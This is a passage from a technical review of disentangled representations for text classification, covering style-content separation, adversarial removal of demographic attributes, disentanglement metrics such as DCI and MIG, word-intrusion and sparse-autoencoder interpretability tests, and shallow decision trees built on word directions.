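- **Several environments.** Suppose a second collection comes from a horror site, where scariness has a variance of 4 and romance still has a variance of 1. S and R remain independent there, but the covariance of a and b is now (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5. This works only if the variances change by different amounts, and ruling out non-linear mixtures takes more variation than this.

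Locatello and colleagues suggest similar ways out, including grouped examples, data with a time order and systems that can interact with what they observe.

They also tested whether the assumptions built into existing methods were enough to separate the factors in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random starts per setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. When a setting that worked well on one dataset was used on another, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model on the same score only 59.3% of the time. So even if some runs separate the factors, nobody can reliably identify those runs without labels.

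### Separation on synthetic text

Zhang and colleagues found much the same on text. They compared nine model configurations on six disentanglement scores, and the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. On YNOC, MAT-VAE took seven of the 18 top-three places (three per score). It took only one on a harder dataset, in which the factors were parts of speech and some were missing from many sentences. The ordinary VAE took three places there, although it had collapsed and used on average only 0.2 of its eight coordinates. A model that encodes almost nothing should not rank among the best at separating factors, so I would not put much weight on these rankings.

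Their most direct test used strings of four letters, each with 20 possible values. They moved from one string's code to another's, one coordinate at a time. With an ideal code, each step would change one letter. They print examples from two of their best-scoring models. The first coordinate changed the first letter in one example and the first two letters in the other. The remaining three coordinates changed nothing in either example.

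The results on ordinary classification were more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on frozen codes for encyclopedia entries and Yahoo questions, and MAT-VAE's codes gave the best accuracy on both. They note that the sparsity of these codes may be part of the reason, so the result isn't clear evidence that disentanglement helped.

### Separating style from content with labels

With labels, an engineer can decide in advance what each part of the vector should hold. John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, split a sentence's code into a style vector s of eight numbers and a content vector c of 128. Style here means positive or negative sentiment. For content they used the words of the sentence, leaving out very common words and words on a list of sentiment terms. With the weights they chose, training minimises

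J = J_rec + 10 · J_style(s) + 3 · J_words(c) − H_style(c) − 0.03 · H_words(s)

J_rec is the reconstruction loss, J_style(s) is the error of a classifier that predicts sentiment from s, and J_words(c) is the error of a classifier that predicts the content words from c. Adding such losses is called multi-task training, and it puts information about sentiment into s and information about content into c.

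The last two terms are adversarial and are meant to remove unwanted information. A further classifier, the adversary, learns to predict sentiment from c. H_style(c) is the entropy of its prediction, which is highest when it gives both labels a probability of 50%. Training alternates between improving the adversary and changing the encoder to raise this entropy. The last term does the same with an adversary that predicts content words from s.

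To change a review's sentiment, John and colleagues keep the content vector c and replace the style vector s with the average style vector of the other sentiment. On Yelp reviews, a separate classifier judged 93.4% of the rewritten sentences to have the intended sentiment, compared with 10.6% when the model was trained with only the reconstruction and KL terms. The rewriting sometimes changed the content too. For example, a sentence about a bed of lettuce and spinach with Italian meats and cheeses became one about "a huge assortment of flavors and italian food".

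They also trained new classifiers to predict sentiment from each part of the code:

| Input to the classifier | Yelp | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (always guess the commoner label) | 60.2% | 51.2% |
| Content vector c | 65.8–69.7% | 67.5–69.3% |
| Style vector s | 97.4% | 81.0–82.1% |

The ranges cover an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE. John and colleagues say the content vector does only slightly better than guessing and conclude that it contains no style information. I think the Amazon figures contradict this, because the content vector beats guessing there by 16 to 18 points, more than half the style vector's margin.

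### What adversarial training leaves behind

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied this kind of leak in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age from the vectors the networks used. The race labels were predicted from location and wording, so they partly reflect dialect. The researchers balanced each dataset so that guessing would score 50%.

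By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was around 50%, which would usually count as success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data:

| Main task and attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
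| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the accuracy above chance in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender. On new tweets, the race classifier in the first row was even more accurate, at 59.7%.

A failing adversary shows only that this particular classifier cannot detect the attribute at this stage of training. The encoder has been changing in response to that classifier, and a new one trained on the fixed encoder can still detect the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could recover the attribute even from the encoder's own training examples, so the encoder had not simply failed to generalize to new text. Rare words were part of the problem, probably because they appeared too seldom for training to adjust their vectors much.

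Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Using five at once reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. No variant removed the attributes completely in every setting. A component that an explanation labels "content" may therefore still carry sentiment or dialect, which the classifier can use.

### Learning aspects from comparisons

Content is easier to handle when someone can say which aspects of it matter. Doctors looking for clinical trials care about the patients, the treatment and the outcomes measured. Jain, Banner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Disentangled Representations of Texts with Application to Biomedical Abstracts*, trained a separate encoder for each of these aspects, with some shared lower layers. Instead of labels, they used triplets: a text d, a text s that resembles it in one aspect, and a text o that resembles it less. The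 loss for a triplet is

max( 0, 1 − sim(d, s) + sim(d, o) )

where sim is the cosine similarity of the vectors for that aspect. The loss is zero once d is closer to s than to o by a margin of 1.

The triplets were built from about 41,000 trial abstracts and the summaries that Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had written for each trial. In the triplets that train the patient encoder, d is an abstract, s is the patient summary of another trial in the same review, and o combines a patient summary from a different review with treatment and outcome summaries from the same review as d. Since o matches d in treatment and outcome, the encoder has to use the patient information to tell s from o.

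Jain and colleagues tested the vectors by taking a trial and measuring how often another trial from the same review was closer to it than a trial from a different review. Random guessing would score 0.5. The three aspect vectors together scored 0.91, compared with 0.87 for a single vector trained with the same loss and 0.76 for Doc2Vec.

One test of separation used 50 abstracts about hip replacement, which was the treatment in some trials and part of the patients' history in others. The treatment vector grouped the abstracts well when hip replacement was the treatment (0.91) and not at all when it described the patients (0.46). The patient vector was less selective, at 0.68 for patients and 0.62 for treatment.

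The method had more trouble with beer reviews. The taste vector identified reviews with the same opinion of the aroma slightly better than the aroma vector did, at 0.94 against 0.93. Reviewers who like a beer's taste usually like its aroma too, so the triplets for the two aspects are nearly the same. On reviews whose opinions of taste and palate differed, the taste vector scored only 0.52 on taste. The method separated the factors better on hotel and restaurant reviews, where the kind of business had no connection with whether a review was positive. The vector for the kind of business scored 0.99 on its own aspect and 0.51 on sentiment, while the sentiment vector scored 0.92 on sentiment and 0.51 on the kind of business. Supervision works well when the training data contain enough texts in which the factors vary independently.

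### Classifiers with topics inside

The obvious next step for explanation is to train the factors and the classifier together. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) does this with a network called HINT. For each sentence, HINT computes a context vector, trained using the document's label, and a topic vector, learned by an autoencoder without the label. A penalty keeps the two kinds of information apart. HINT then combines the context vectors of sentences with similar topics and predicts the label from the average of the results. For a film review, its explanation might show a negative group of sentences about the acting and a positive group about the soundtrack.

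HINT was also accurate, scoring 89.1% on IMDB film reviews, 98.4% on Yelp reviews of health care and 95.4% on Guardian news, about one percentage point higher than BERT on each. Three evaluators rated its explanations 4.28 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.06 for the next best method. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.37, and they could judge whether an explanation fitted the prediction but could not see how the network had reached it.

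The topics determine how strongly sentences influence one another, but the network predicts the label from the context vectors. When Yan and colleagues removed the part of the network that uses the topics this way, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on the two review datasets and 0.5 on the news data. A topic in the explanation can therefore describe a sentence correctly but have little influence on the label.

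One of the comparison systems, a topic model called Scholar, does predict the label from its topics. It scored 86.1%, 96.9% and 94.0%, which is 1.4 to 3 points below HINT but at most 1.5 points below BERT. That seems a small loss in exchange for factors that the classifier has to use, although the topics still have to make sense to people.

### Separating factors in pretrained language models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Yingji Zhang's University of Manchester doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), applies the same ideas to pretrained transformers. One starting point is Optimus, an earlier VAE that uses BERT as its encoder and GPT-2, an early left-to-right model from OpenAI, as its decoder. Optimus feeds the code into every layer of GPT-2, so the code can influence the whole sentence.

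Zhang wanted to separate short scientific statements, such as "animals require food for survival", by the word in each grammatical role, for example "animal" as subject or "require" as verb. Zhang froze an autoencoder made from BERT and GPT-2 and added a small invertible network that rearranges the autoencoder's codes. With supervision, training pulls sentences with the same word in the same role towards a common centre.

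A nearest-neighbour classifier then had to identify the word from the code:

| Role | Optimus | Invertible network, no supervision | Invertible network, with supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | 97.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| Verb | 91.1% | 86.9% | 92.2% |

The supervised version improved on Optimus by about one point, while the unsupervised version did worse. The gain was more visible in generation. In the steps between two sentences that both used "require", Optimus changed the verb to "produce", "make" and "eat", while the supervised version kept "require" throughout. An invertible network can make a factor easier to find and change, but it cannot discard information, so a classifier can still use everything else in the original code.

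Zhang also used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer but still small language model, as the decoder of a VAE for reasoning tasks, aiming to keep different rules of inference apart in the code. This worked better when the loss for identifying the rule had a weight of 1.0. At 0.1, the model had difficulty learning the rules, and Zhang suspects that it relied on memorised examples instead. Even with pretrained models, the separation depended on someone naming the factors and supplying the labels.

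## Measuring whether factors are separate and understandable

Anyone explaining a classifier with a set of factors should first check that each component tracks one factor and that people can recognise which one. Researchers developed the standard scores for the first check mostly on images whose factors they had set themselves. The second check needs human judges, or a language model whose answers reliably match theirs.

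### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). The scores compare a representation with the true factors behind each example. For each factor, a regression model learns to predict its value from all the components of the representation. The model must also yield an importance for each component. In a linear model, this is the absolute value of the component's weight. In a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, it reflects how often the trees split on the component.

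Let R_ij be the importance of component i for predicting factor j. With K factors, the disentanglement of component i is

D_i = 1 − H_K(P_i), where P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik and H_K(P_i) = −Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

H_K, the entropy of the row, is 0 if the component matters for only one factor and 1 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is the average of the D_i, weighted by each component's share of the total importance, so components that predict nothing have little effect on it.

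Suppose two components have these importances for how scary and how romantic a film is:

| Component | Scary | Romantic | Entropy | D_i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the two components have equal weight and D is the mean of their scores, 0.40. This seems low for components that are each mostly about one factor, because entropy rises steeply when even a small share of importance falls on another factor. A component with 90% of its importance on one factor still loses almost half of its score.

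Completeness applies the same idea to the columns. Dividing each column by its sum gives a distribution over the L components, and the completeness of factor j, C_j, is 1 minus the entropy of that distribution, with logarithms to base L. It is 1 if only one component contributes to predicting factor j. In the example, completeness is 0.32 for scary and 0.50 for romantic, which average 0.41. Informativeness is the prediction error of the regression models.

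Disentanglement (D) and completeness can differ a lot. If two components measure scariness equally well and a third measures romance, D is 1, but the completeness for scariness is 1 − log₃ 2, or 0.37. Low disentanglement is worse for an explanation, because no single name fits a component that mixes scariness with romance. Two copies of a scariness score are redundant, but readers can still understand them.

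Informativeness can be perfect when the other two scores are zero. When we turned the films' coordinates by 45 degrees, for example, a linear model could still recover scariness exactly, but it gave both coordinates the same weight. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) discuss this case in *DCI-ES* and add a score called explicitness, which measures how complex a model has to be to recover the factors. If informativeness and explicitness are high but disentanglement is low, the factors are present as directions that don't line up with the components. The word-direction method can help with such a representation, but a shallow decision tree on the raw components can't do much with it.

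Both D and C depend on choices unrelated to the representation, such as which regression model is used to compute them. Eastwood and Williams scored four models on computer-generated images of a teapot, varying its colour and the viewing angle. The β-VAE got a disentanglement score of 0.66 with a linear regression model and 0.90 with a random forest. The ordinary VAE scored slightly higher than the β-VAE with the linear model (0.67) but lower with the random forest (0.86). A DCI score therefore means little unless the regression model is stated, and even then small differences between methods aren't informative.

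*How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, a 2019 paper, objects to the entropy itself, arguing that a component should score highly if it reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly. Suppose a component has an importance of 0.9 for one of 11 factors. D_i is 0.86 if the remaining 0.1 all falls on one other factor, but 0.77 if it is spread evenly over the other ten, even though the even spread looks more like harmless noise.

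### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, avoid the regression model altogether. Mutual information, I(z; v), is the amount by which knowing component z reduces the uncertainty about factor v. Their mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two components that reveal most about each factor:

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [ I(z_a; v_k) − I(z_b; v_k) ] / H(v_k)

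Here z_a and z_b are the components with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor v_k, and H(v_k) is the factor's entropy, which is the most mutual information any component could have with it. If scariness has four equally common levels, its entropy is 2 bits. If the top two components have 1.6 and 0.4 bits of mutual information with scariness, the gap is (1.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.6.

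Subtracting the second-best component's value lowers the score of a rotated representation, in which several components each contain information about the same factor. It also penalises duplicates, so two equally good scariness components have a gap of 0, although a reader could use either.

MIG can also err in the other direction, by giving a high score to a component that mixes factors. Suppose one component stores 3 × scary + romantic for films scored from 0 to 2 on each, and the other component is constant. The slasher gets 6, the love story 2 and the gothic romance 8. The first component determines both factors and the second carries no information about either, so MIG is 1, the best possible score. DCI disentanglement would be 0. MIG is closer to completeness than to disentanglement, so someone who wants readable components should not report it alone.

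### Unknown factors

All of these scores require the true value of every factor for many examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes DCI from 10,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. The true values are already known for generated data, such as the teapot images or sentences built from a list of names, cities and years. For film reviews, somebody would have to choose the factors and then score 15,000 reviews on each one. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021), a review, describes robust scores for real-world data as an open challenge even for images.

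Scoring a few factors is more realistic, but the result then depends on which factors are scored. Suppose a component responds equally to scariness and slow pacing, and nobody has scored pacing. The component predicts scariness and no other scored factor, so its disentanglement is a perfect 1.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) proposes two scores that would detect this. Minimality is the share of the information in a component z that concerns its factor v, I(z; v) / I(z; x), where x is the whole input. Sufficiency is the share of the input's information about v that z holds, I(v; z) / I(v; x). If a component carries 4 bits about a review and 2 of them concern scariness, its minimality is 0.5, whatever the other 2 bits are about. When Almudévar and Ortega added noise to artificial components, only minimality fell among the scores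 they compared. Minimality still needs labels for the factor of interest, but not for anything else.

### Correlated factors

Factors in real data are also often correlated. Scary films are often gory, and the beer reviewers who liked a beer's taste usually liked its aroma. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit, where a component that encodes only shape still carries a lot of information about colour, because something shaped like a banana is probably yellow.

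The mutual information gap (MIG) penalizes a representation when factors are correlated, even if it separates them perfectly. Suppose half of all films are scary, half are gory, and the two labels agree for 90% of films. A perfect representation has one component for each label. The scariness component carries 1 bit of information about scariness, but the gore component also carries 0.53 bits, so MIG is 0.47 instead of its maximum of 1. Almudévar and Ortega built artificial representations with four factors and found that when the factors were strongly dependent, MIG stayed below its maximum even if each component copied exactly one factor.

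The DCI disentanglement and completeness scores hardly changed with the amount of dependence between factors, which Almudévar and Ortega consider a flaw. They think a component that mixes scariness with gore should score higher when the two nearly always agree, since most of its information is then about scariness anyway. That is reasonable for prediction but less so for explanation. If a component labeled "scary" partly tracks gore, the label will mislead readers about films that are scary but not gory, or gory but not scary.

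Correlation also affects training. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that if the true factors are correlated and a model assumes independent components, as a standard VAE does, the model can fit the data perfectly only by mixing the factors. If it separated them, it would generate combinations that the data rarely contain. They then trained 4,260 models, all on images. On one dataset they made an object's size depend strongly on the viewing angle and trained 180 models. Even the one with the best DCI score had two components that each mixed size with angle.

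### Asking people to find the odd word out

For most text collections, the practical alternative is to show the factors to people. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the usual test, word intrusion, for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Participants saw the six words in random order and chose the one that didn't belong. Nearly everyone picks "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but people can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

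The score, model precision, is the share of participants who find the intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σ_s 1(i_s = ω)

S is the number of participants, i_s is the word that participant s chose, ω is the true intruder, and 1(…) is 1 if i_s and ω match and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives a precision of about 0.17. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" instead of the intruder, so the topic's precision was at most 0.125.

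Eight people did each batch of ten tasks, and each was paid 7 to 15 cents per batch, so testing 100 factors would have cost at most $12 in wages at 2009 rates.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. They also measured fit, the probability each model gave to the words of unseen articles. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that often occur together, generally had the best fit but did worst in the tests with people. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its average log likelihood per word was −7.39, compared with −7.43 for LDA. Models with better fit tended to have lower precision. A document representation that predicts text well may therefore have factors that are harder to understand.

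The test itself may account for part of the correlated model's poor result. Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot even if both topics are coherent. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, had a similar difficulty with articles on the philosophy of science. They concluded that in specialised fields, the intruder's similarity to the topic needs more attention than it usually gets.

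Ager proposes testing the labels of feature directions with word intrusion, in which people try to spot a word taken from another cluster, but leaves this for future work. Ager also suggests asking experts, such as doctors, whether decision trees for their field make sense. Word intrusion would probably expose incoherent clusters, but it would not detect a direction that ranks documents poorly if its words are coherent. For example, anyone would spot "explosion" as an intruder among "romance, love, cute", yet that direction ranks a film about puppies above a mild romance.

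Chang and colleagues' second test, topic intrusion, covers this gap. Participants see a document's title and opening, along with its three most probable topics and one improbable topic. The article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, was easy for participants, but the one on "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, was hard. The equivalent test for feature directions would show people "fence" with several of its highest-ranked features and one low-ranked feature. They would presumably have trouble, since "fence" ranked first for both death and dreams.

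### Automatic substitutes for human judges

Researchers often replace word intrusion with automated coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words occur near one another in a reference collection. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) compared automated coherence with human judgments for one classical and two neural topic models. One model had the best automated scores, but no model came out best in the human tests.

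Prouteau and colleagues tested six kinds of topic model on 16,917 philosophy of science articles, with ten philosophy undergraduates as judges. They too found that coherence and word intrusion did not always agree. They also introduced a test of whether topics are distinct, in which judges see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. The mixed sets combine words from each topic and the one most similar to it, so the judges face the hardest pairs. The judges' answers seemed to follow an automated measure, the share of top words that no other topic repeats. The test gives some human evidence on separation without a list of true factors, though only for one collection.

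Language models have made a more ambitious substitute possible, which researchers apply mainly to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a language model's hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, with an activation that says how strongly it is present. There are usually thousands of features and none comes with a name, so researchers label them automatically:

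1. They run the model on a large body of text and record where each feature is active.
2. They show a language model some of the passages with high activations, and it writes a short description, such as "references to cold storage".
3. They give a language model only this description and new passages, and it predicts the feature's activations. The better the predictions, the higher the score.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes three versions of the last step. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at a given token, which takes a lot of compute and works only with large models. In detection, it predicts whether a passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, whether a highlighted token does.

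### What automated labels miss

A feature may score low because it is meaningless, because the first model described it badly, or because the second misapplied a good description. Paulo and Belrose also question the assumption that every understandable feature has a short description. Instead of using descriptions, they adapted the intrusion test. The judge sees five passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out.

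Paulo and Belrose tried this on 56 features from SAEs trained on a very small language model. They served as the human judges, which probably helped their accuracy. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% for the strongest activations, where guessing would give 20%. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, though the model usually did somewhat worse than the judges. On a smaller set, the model's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and only 0.69 with the other's.

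Paulo and Belrose also used a variant of the test to check whether activations measure degree, as the word-direction method assumes its rankings do. All five passages activated the feature, but one did so much more or much less strongly than the rest. Another language model identified the odd passage 51% of the time when its activation was very weak and the others were very strong. In the reverse case, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They found no clear evidence of features that work as clean scales.

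High scores can also mislead. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "freezer" but is described as "household appliances". If the test passages where the feature is inactive are chosen at random, hardly any will mention an appliance, and the description will score almost perfectly. Passages about ovens and dishwashers would reveal that it is too broad. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report that automated descriptions are often broad summaries like this one, and cite work in which giving the labelling model more context made its descriptions vaguer.

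A harder test is to replace the features' real activations with those predicted from their descriptions. If the descriptions captured the features fully, the language model would perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

Liu and Deng mainly object that a description of when a feature is active leaves out what the feature does to the model's output. They looked instead at which words each feature makes more likely. On average, 24% of features in one size of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, and 26% in another passed three tests for promoting a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". The other three quarters are not necessarily meaningless, because Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass, and a feature for a formal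 tone might not favour any small group of words. But those features have fluent descriptions too, and a reader cannot tell whether a description is informative about the model's output without changing the feature.

### Whether better scores help people

Few studies have tested whether representations with higher disentanglement scores are easier for people to understand. Most test whether such representations help another program. Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets, then tested how well a random forest trained on 1,000 examples could predict each factor from a single component. When the factors were independent, most disentanglement scores correlated moderately or strongly with the forest's accuracy. As the factors became more dependent, this correlation fell sharply for every score except sufficiency. Almudévar and Ortega also measured whether changing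 one factor affected only the matching component. Most of the standard scores correlated weakly or negatively with this property, even when the factors were independent.

*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Dmitry Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) compared disentanglement methods with concept-based methods, which learn factors that people have named and labelled. On image data, both kinds of method could need a lot of data, and their results could depend heavily on the task and on how the concepts were represented. The comparison measured predictive performance, so it gives no direct evidence about whether people understand the factors.

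Andrew Ross and colleagues did test people in the same year, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants adjusted the components of a model's representation until its output matched a target. On synthetic data, their performance distinguished disentangled from entangled models much more reliably than the other tests in the study. On images of handwritten digits, their performance also distinguished methods that researchers had long believed, but not shown, to differ in interpretability. This is the best evidence that separating factors helps people, but it comes from simple pictures, where participants can immediately see the effect of each change.

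Text would make the same task slower and its results harder to interpret. Participants would have to read a new review after every adjustment. Text decoders also sometimes change more than the intended factor, as with the sentence about lettuce and Italian meats, so a participant could fail because of the decoder. The word-direction method has no decoder, so its factors can only be tested by showing people words and documents.

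## Classifying documents with shallow decision trees

The standard disentanglement scores need the true value of every factor, which almost no text collection has. Many collections come with categories, though, such as film genres or the newsgroup a post came from, and Ager used these for a more direct test of the word directions. If the directions capture the main properties of films, a classifier should recognise a genre from very few directions, so the test uses shallow decision trees.

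### Why limit the depth

A tree of depth one compares one feature with one threshold. For example, it can decide whether a post is about cars only by checking how high the post ranks on a single direction. If such a tree does well, that feature nearly matches the category. A poor score is harder to interpret, because some categories are mixtures that no single property would capture. A tree of depth three can contain up to seven tests, but each document goes through at most three of them.

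Training builds the tree from the top down. It tries every available feature and threshold and keeps the test that makes the two resulting groups as pure as possible. One common measure is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group that belongs to the category. If 40 out of 1,000 films are sports films, the impurity is 0.077. Suppose a test splits the films into a group of 50, including 30 sports films, and a group of 950, including the other 10. The impurities of the two groups are 0.48 and 0.021, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.044. If no other test gives a lower average, the tree uses this one, and the search repeats within each group.

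In Ager's tree for sports films, the first test uses a cluster about coaches and teams, and a test lower down uses the same cluster again. A second threshold on the same ranking can separate films about sport from films that only include some sport. The overfitted "virus" test is at the third level. A group at that level may contain only a handful of sports films, but training can still choose from dozens or hundreds of clusters, so one of them is likely to pick out a stray film by chance. The mistake is easy to see in a tree this small, and someone could remove the test.

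### Nine tasks in five collections

| Collection | Documents | Categories to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18,302 posts | 20 discussion groups |
| Reuters | 10,655 news stories from 1987 | 21 subjects, such as corn, gold and company earnings |
| IMDB sentiment | 50,000 film reviews | Positive or negative |
| Films | 13,978 films, each with all its reviews | 23 genres, 100 plot keywords, 7 age ratings |
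| Place types | 1,383 Flickr tags | 9, 7 and 17 categories from Foursquare, GeoNames and OpenCYC |

Ager made document vectors with PCA, MDS, Doc2Vec and averaged word vectors, in 50, 100 and 200 dimensions where the data allowed. The inputs to the trees were the raw coordinates, rankings on single word directions, or rankings on clusters of directions. The baselines were PPMI word weights and LDA topic proportions. Ager kept a third of each collection as the test set and used a fifth of the remaining documents to choose the settings for each task, including the number of directions and whether to give rare categories more weight.

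The results are F1 scores because accuracy is misleading for rare categories. Each newsgroup has about 5% of the posts, so a classifier that always answers "no" is about 95% accurate. The best depth-three trees on single directions were only 96.3% accurate, but they found 45% of each group's posts on average, and 67% of the posts they picked out belonged to the group.

### How the features compare with words and topics

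These are the scores at depth three. The last column gives the best score of a linear classifier that uses all the raw coordinates.

| Task | Raw vectors | Single directions | Clusters | Word weights | Topics | Linear classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.356 | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.628 |
| Reuters | 0.501 | 0.720 | 0.583 | 0.723 | 0.536 | 0.761 |
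| IMDB sentiment | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.811 | 0.893 |
| Film genres | 0.354 | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.483 | 0.455 | 0.532 |

The directions help a small tree classify documents. With 50-dimensional Doc2Vec vectors, the newsgroup score rises from 0.280 on the raw coordinates to 0.537 on single directions, although every direction is a weighted sum of the same 50 numbers. The tree had 1,000 or 2,000 directions to choose from but only 50 coordinates, which probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Trees given only 50 clusters, no more than the number of coordinates in the smallest vectors, still scored 0.485.

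Raw scores were a poor guide to which document vectors would work best after Ager extracted directions from them. PCA had the best raw scores on the newsgroups at every depth, probably because its axes are chosen to be informative, while those of the other methods are more or less arbitrary. With the extracted directions, Doc2Vec did better than PCA at depths two and three.

The advantage over words and topics is smaller. Across the nine tasks and three tree depths, the better of single directions and clusters beat both word weights and topics in 21 of 27 comparisons and tied in one. Word weights won on plot keywords at depth one (0.243 against 0.230), on the Foursquare categories at depth two (0.512 against 0.507) and on Reuters at depth three. Topics won at depth one on the newsgroups (0.431 against 0.418) and on sentiment (0.790 against 0.784). Of these five exceptions, Ager's summary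 mentions only plot keywords and Foursquare.

Ager's explanation for the keyword result is that a plot keyword such as "new york city" often matches particular words in the reviews, and words this rare may have little influence on the document vectors. Something similar may explain why clustering hurt performance so much on Reuters. Several Reuters subjects are commodities, such as sugar, coffee and gold, so the subject's name is often the best word to look for. Clustering averages that word's direction with those of related words, which would make it less specific.

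With trees of depth one on the newsgroups, directions and topics had similar scores but made different mistakes. The topic trees found 74% of each group's posts, but only 30% of their picks were correct. The direction trees found 34% of the posts, and 54% of their picks were correct. The topic trees are therefore better for someone who minds missing posts more than false alarms, and the direction trees are better for someone with the opposite preference.

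Small differences in these tables don't mean much. The summary scores use the best vector space at each depth, out of twelve on the newsgroups, while the word weights had only one version. Nine of the twelve spaces beat the baselines' 0.444 at depth three, one by only 0.001, and the other three scored below 0.40. Some results also look erratic. On sentiment, trees on K-means clusters scored 0.674 at depth one, 0.844 at depth two and 0.707 at depth three. A depth-three tree can do everything a depth-two tree can, so the drop probably comes from overfitting or an unlucky choice of settings.

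The small trees are less accurate than the linear classifier by 9 points on the newsgroups, 4 on Reuters, 7 on sentiment and about 3 on film genres. That loss seems reasonable for a classifier that fits on half a page, except perhaps on the newsgroups, where even the linear classifier misclassifies many posts.

### What repairing the space adds

The 2018 repair by Ager and colleagues moves documents so that their rankings agree better with the word counts. Ager measured its effect in a separate experiment, using trees of depth one, depth three and unlimited depth. The table shows the scores before and after the repair, along with the score of a depth-one tree on topics.

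| Task and vectors | Depth one | Depth three | Unlimited | Topics, depth one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups, MDS | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups, Doc2Vec | 0.29 → 0.44 | 0.34 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Film genres, MDS | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.52 |
| IMDB sentiment, PCA | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.79 |
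| Foursquare places, MDS | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.55 |

Film genre classification improved the most. A tree with a single test did better after the repair than a tree of unlimited depth had done before the repair. A genre such as horror has its own vocabulary, so a better ranking for "gore, gory, horror, gruesome" directly helps identify it.

Sentiment has no such cluster. The directions in that collection mostly describe themes and properties of films, and improving them can distort whatever separates good reviews from bad ones. With averaged word vectors, the depth-one score on sentiment fell from 0.74 to 0.72.

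Topics still scored higher on the place types in five of six comparisons at depths one and three. Ager notes that some of these categories, such as geological features, are very specific and may not be prominent among Flickr tags. The repair also left the MDS scores for GeoNames and OpenCYC unchanged at both depths.

Unlimited trees gained little or got worse because they don't need good directions. With enough tests, a tree can approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of small cuts, and Ager notes that such trees can do reasonably well even on random directions. The repair also favours the chosen clusters and weakens other structure in the space, which a large tree could have used. These results fit the conflict between similarity and ranking that Ager and colleagues described.

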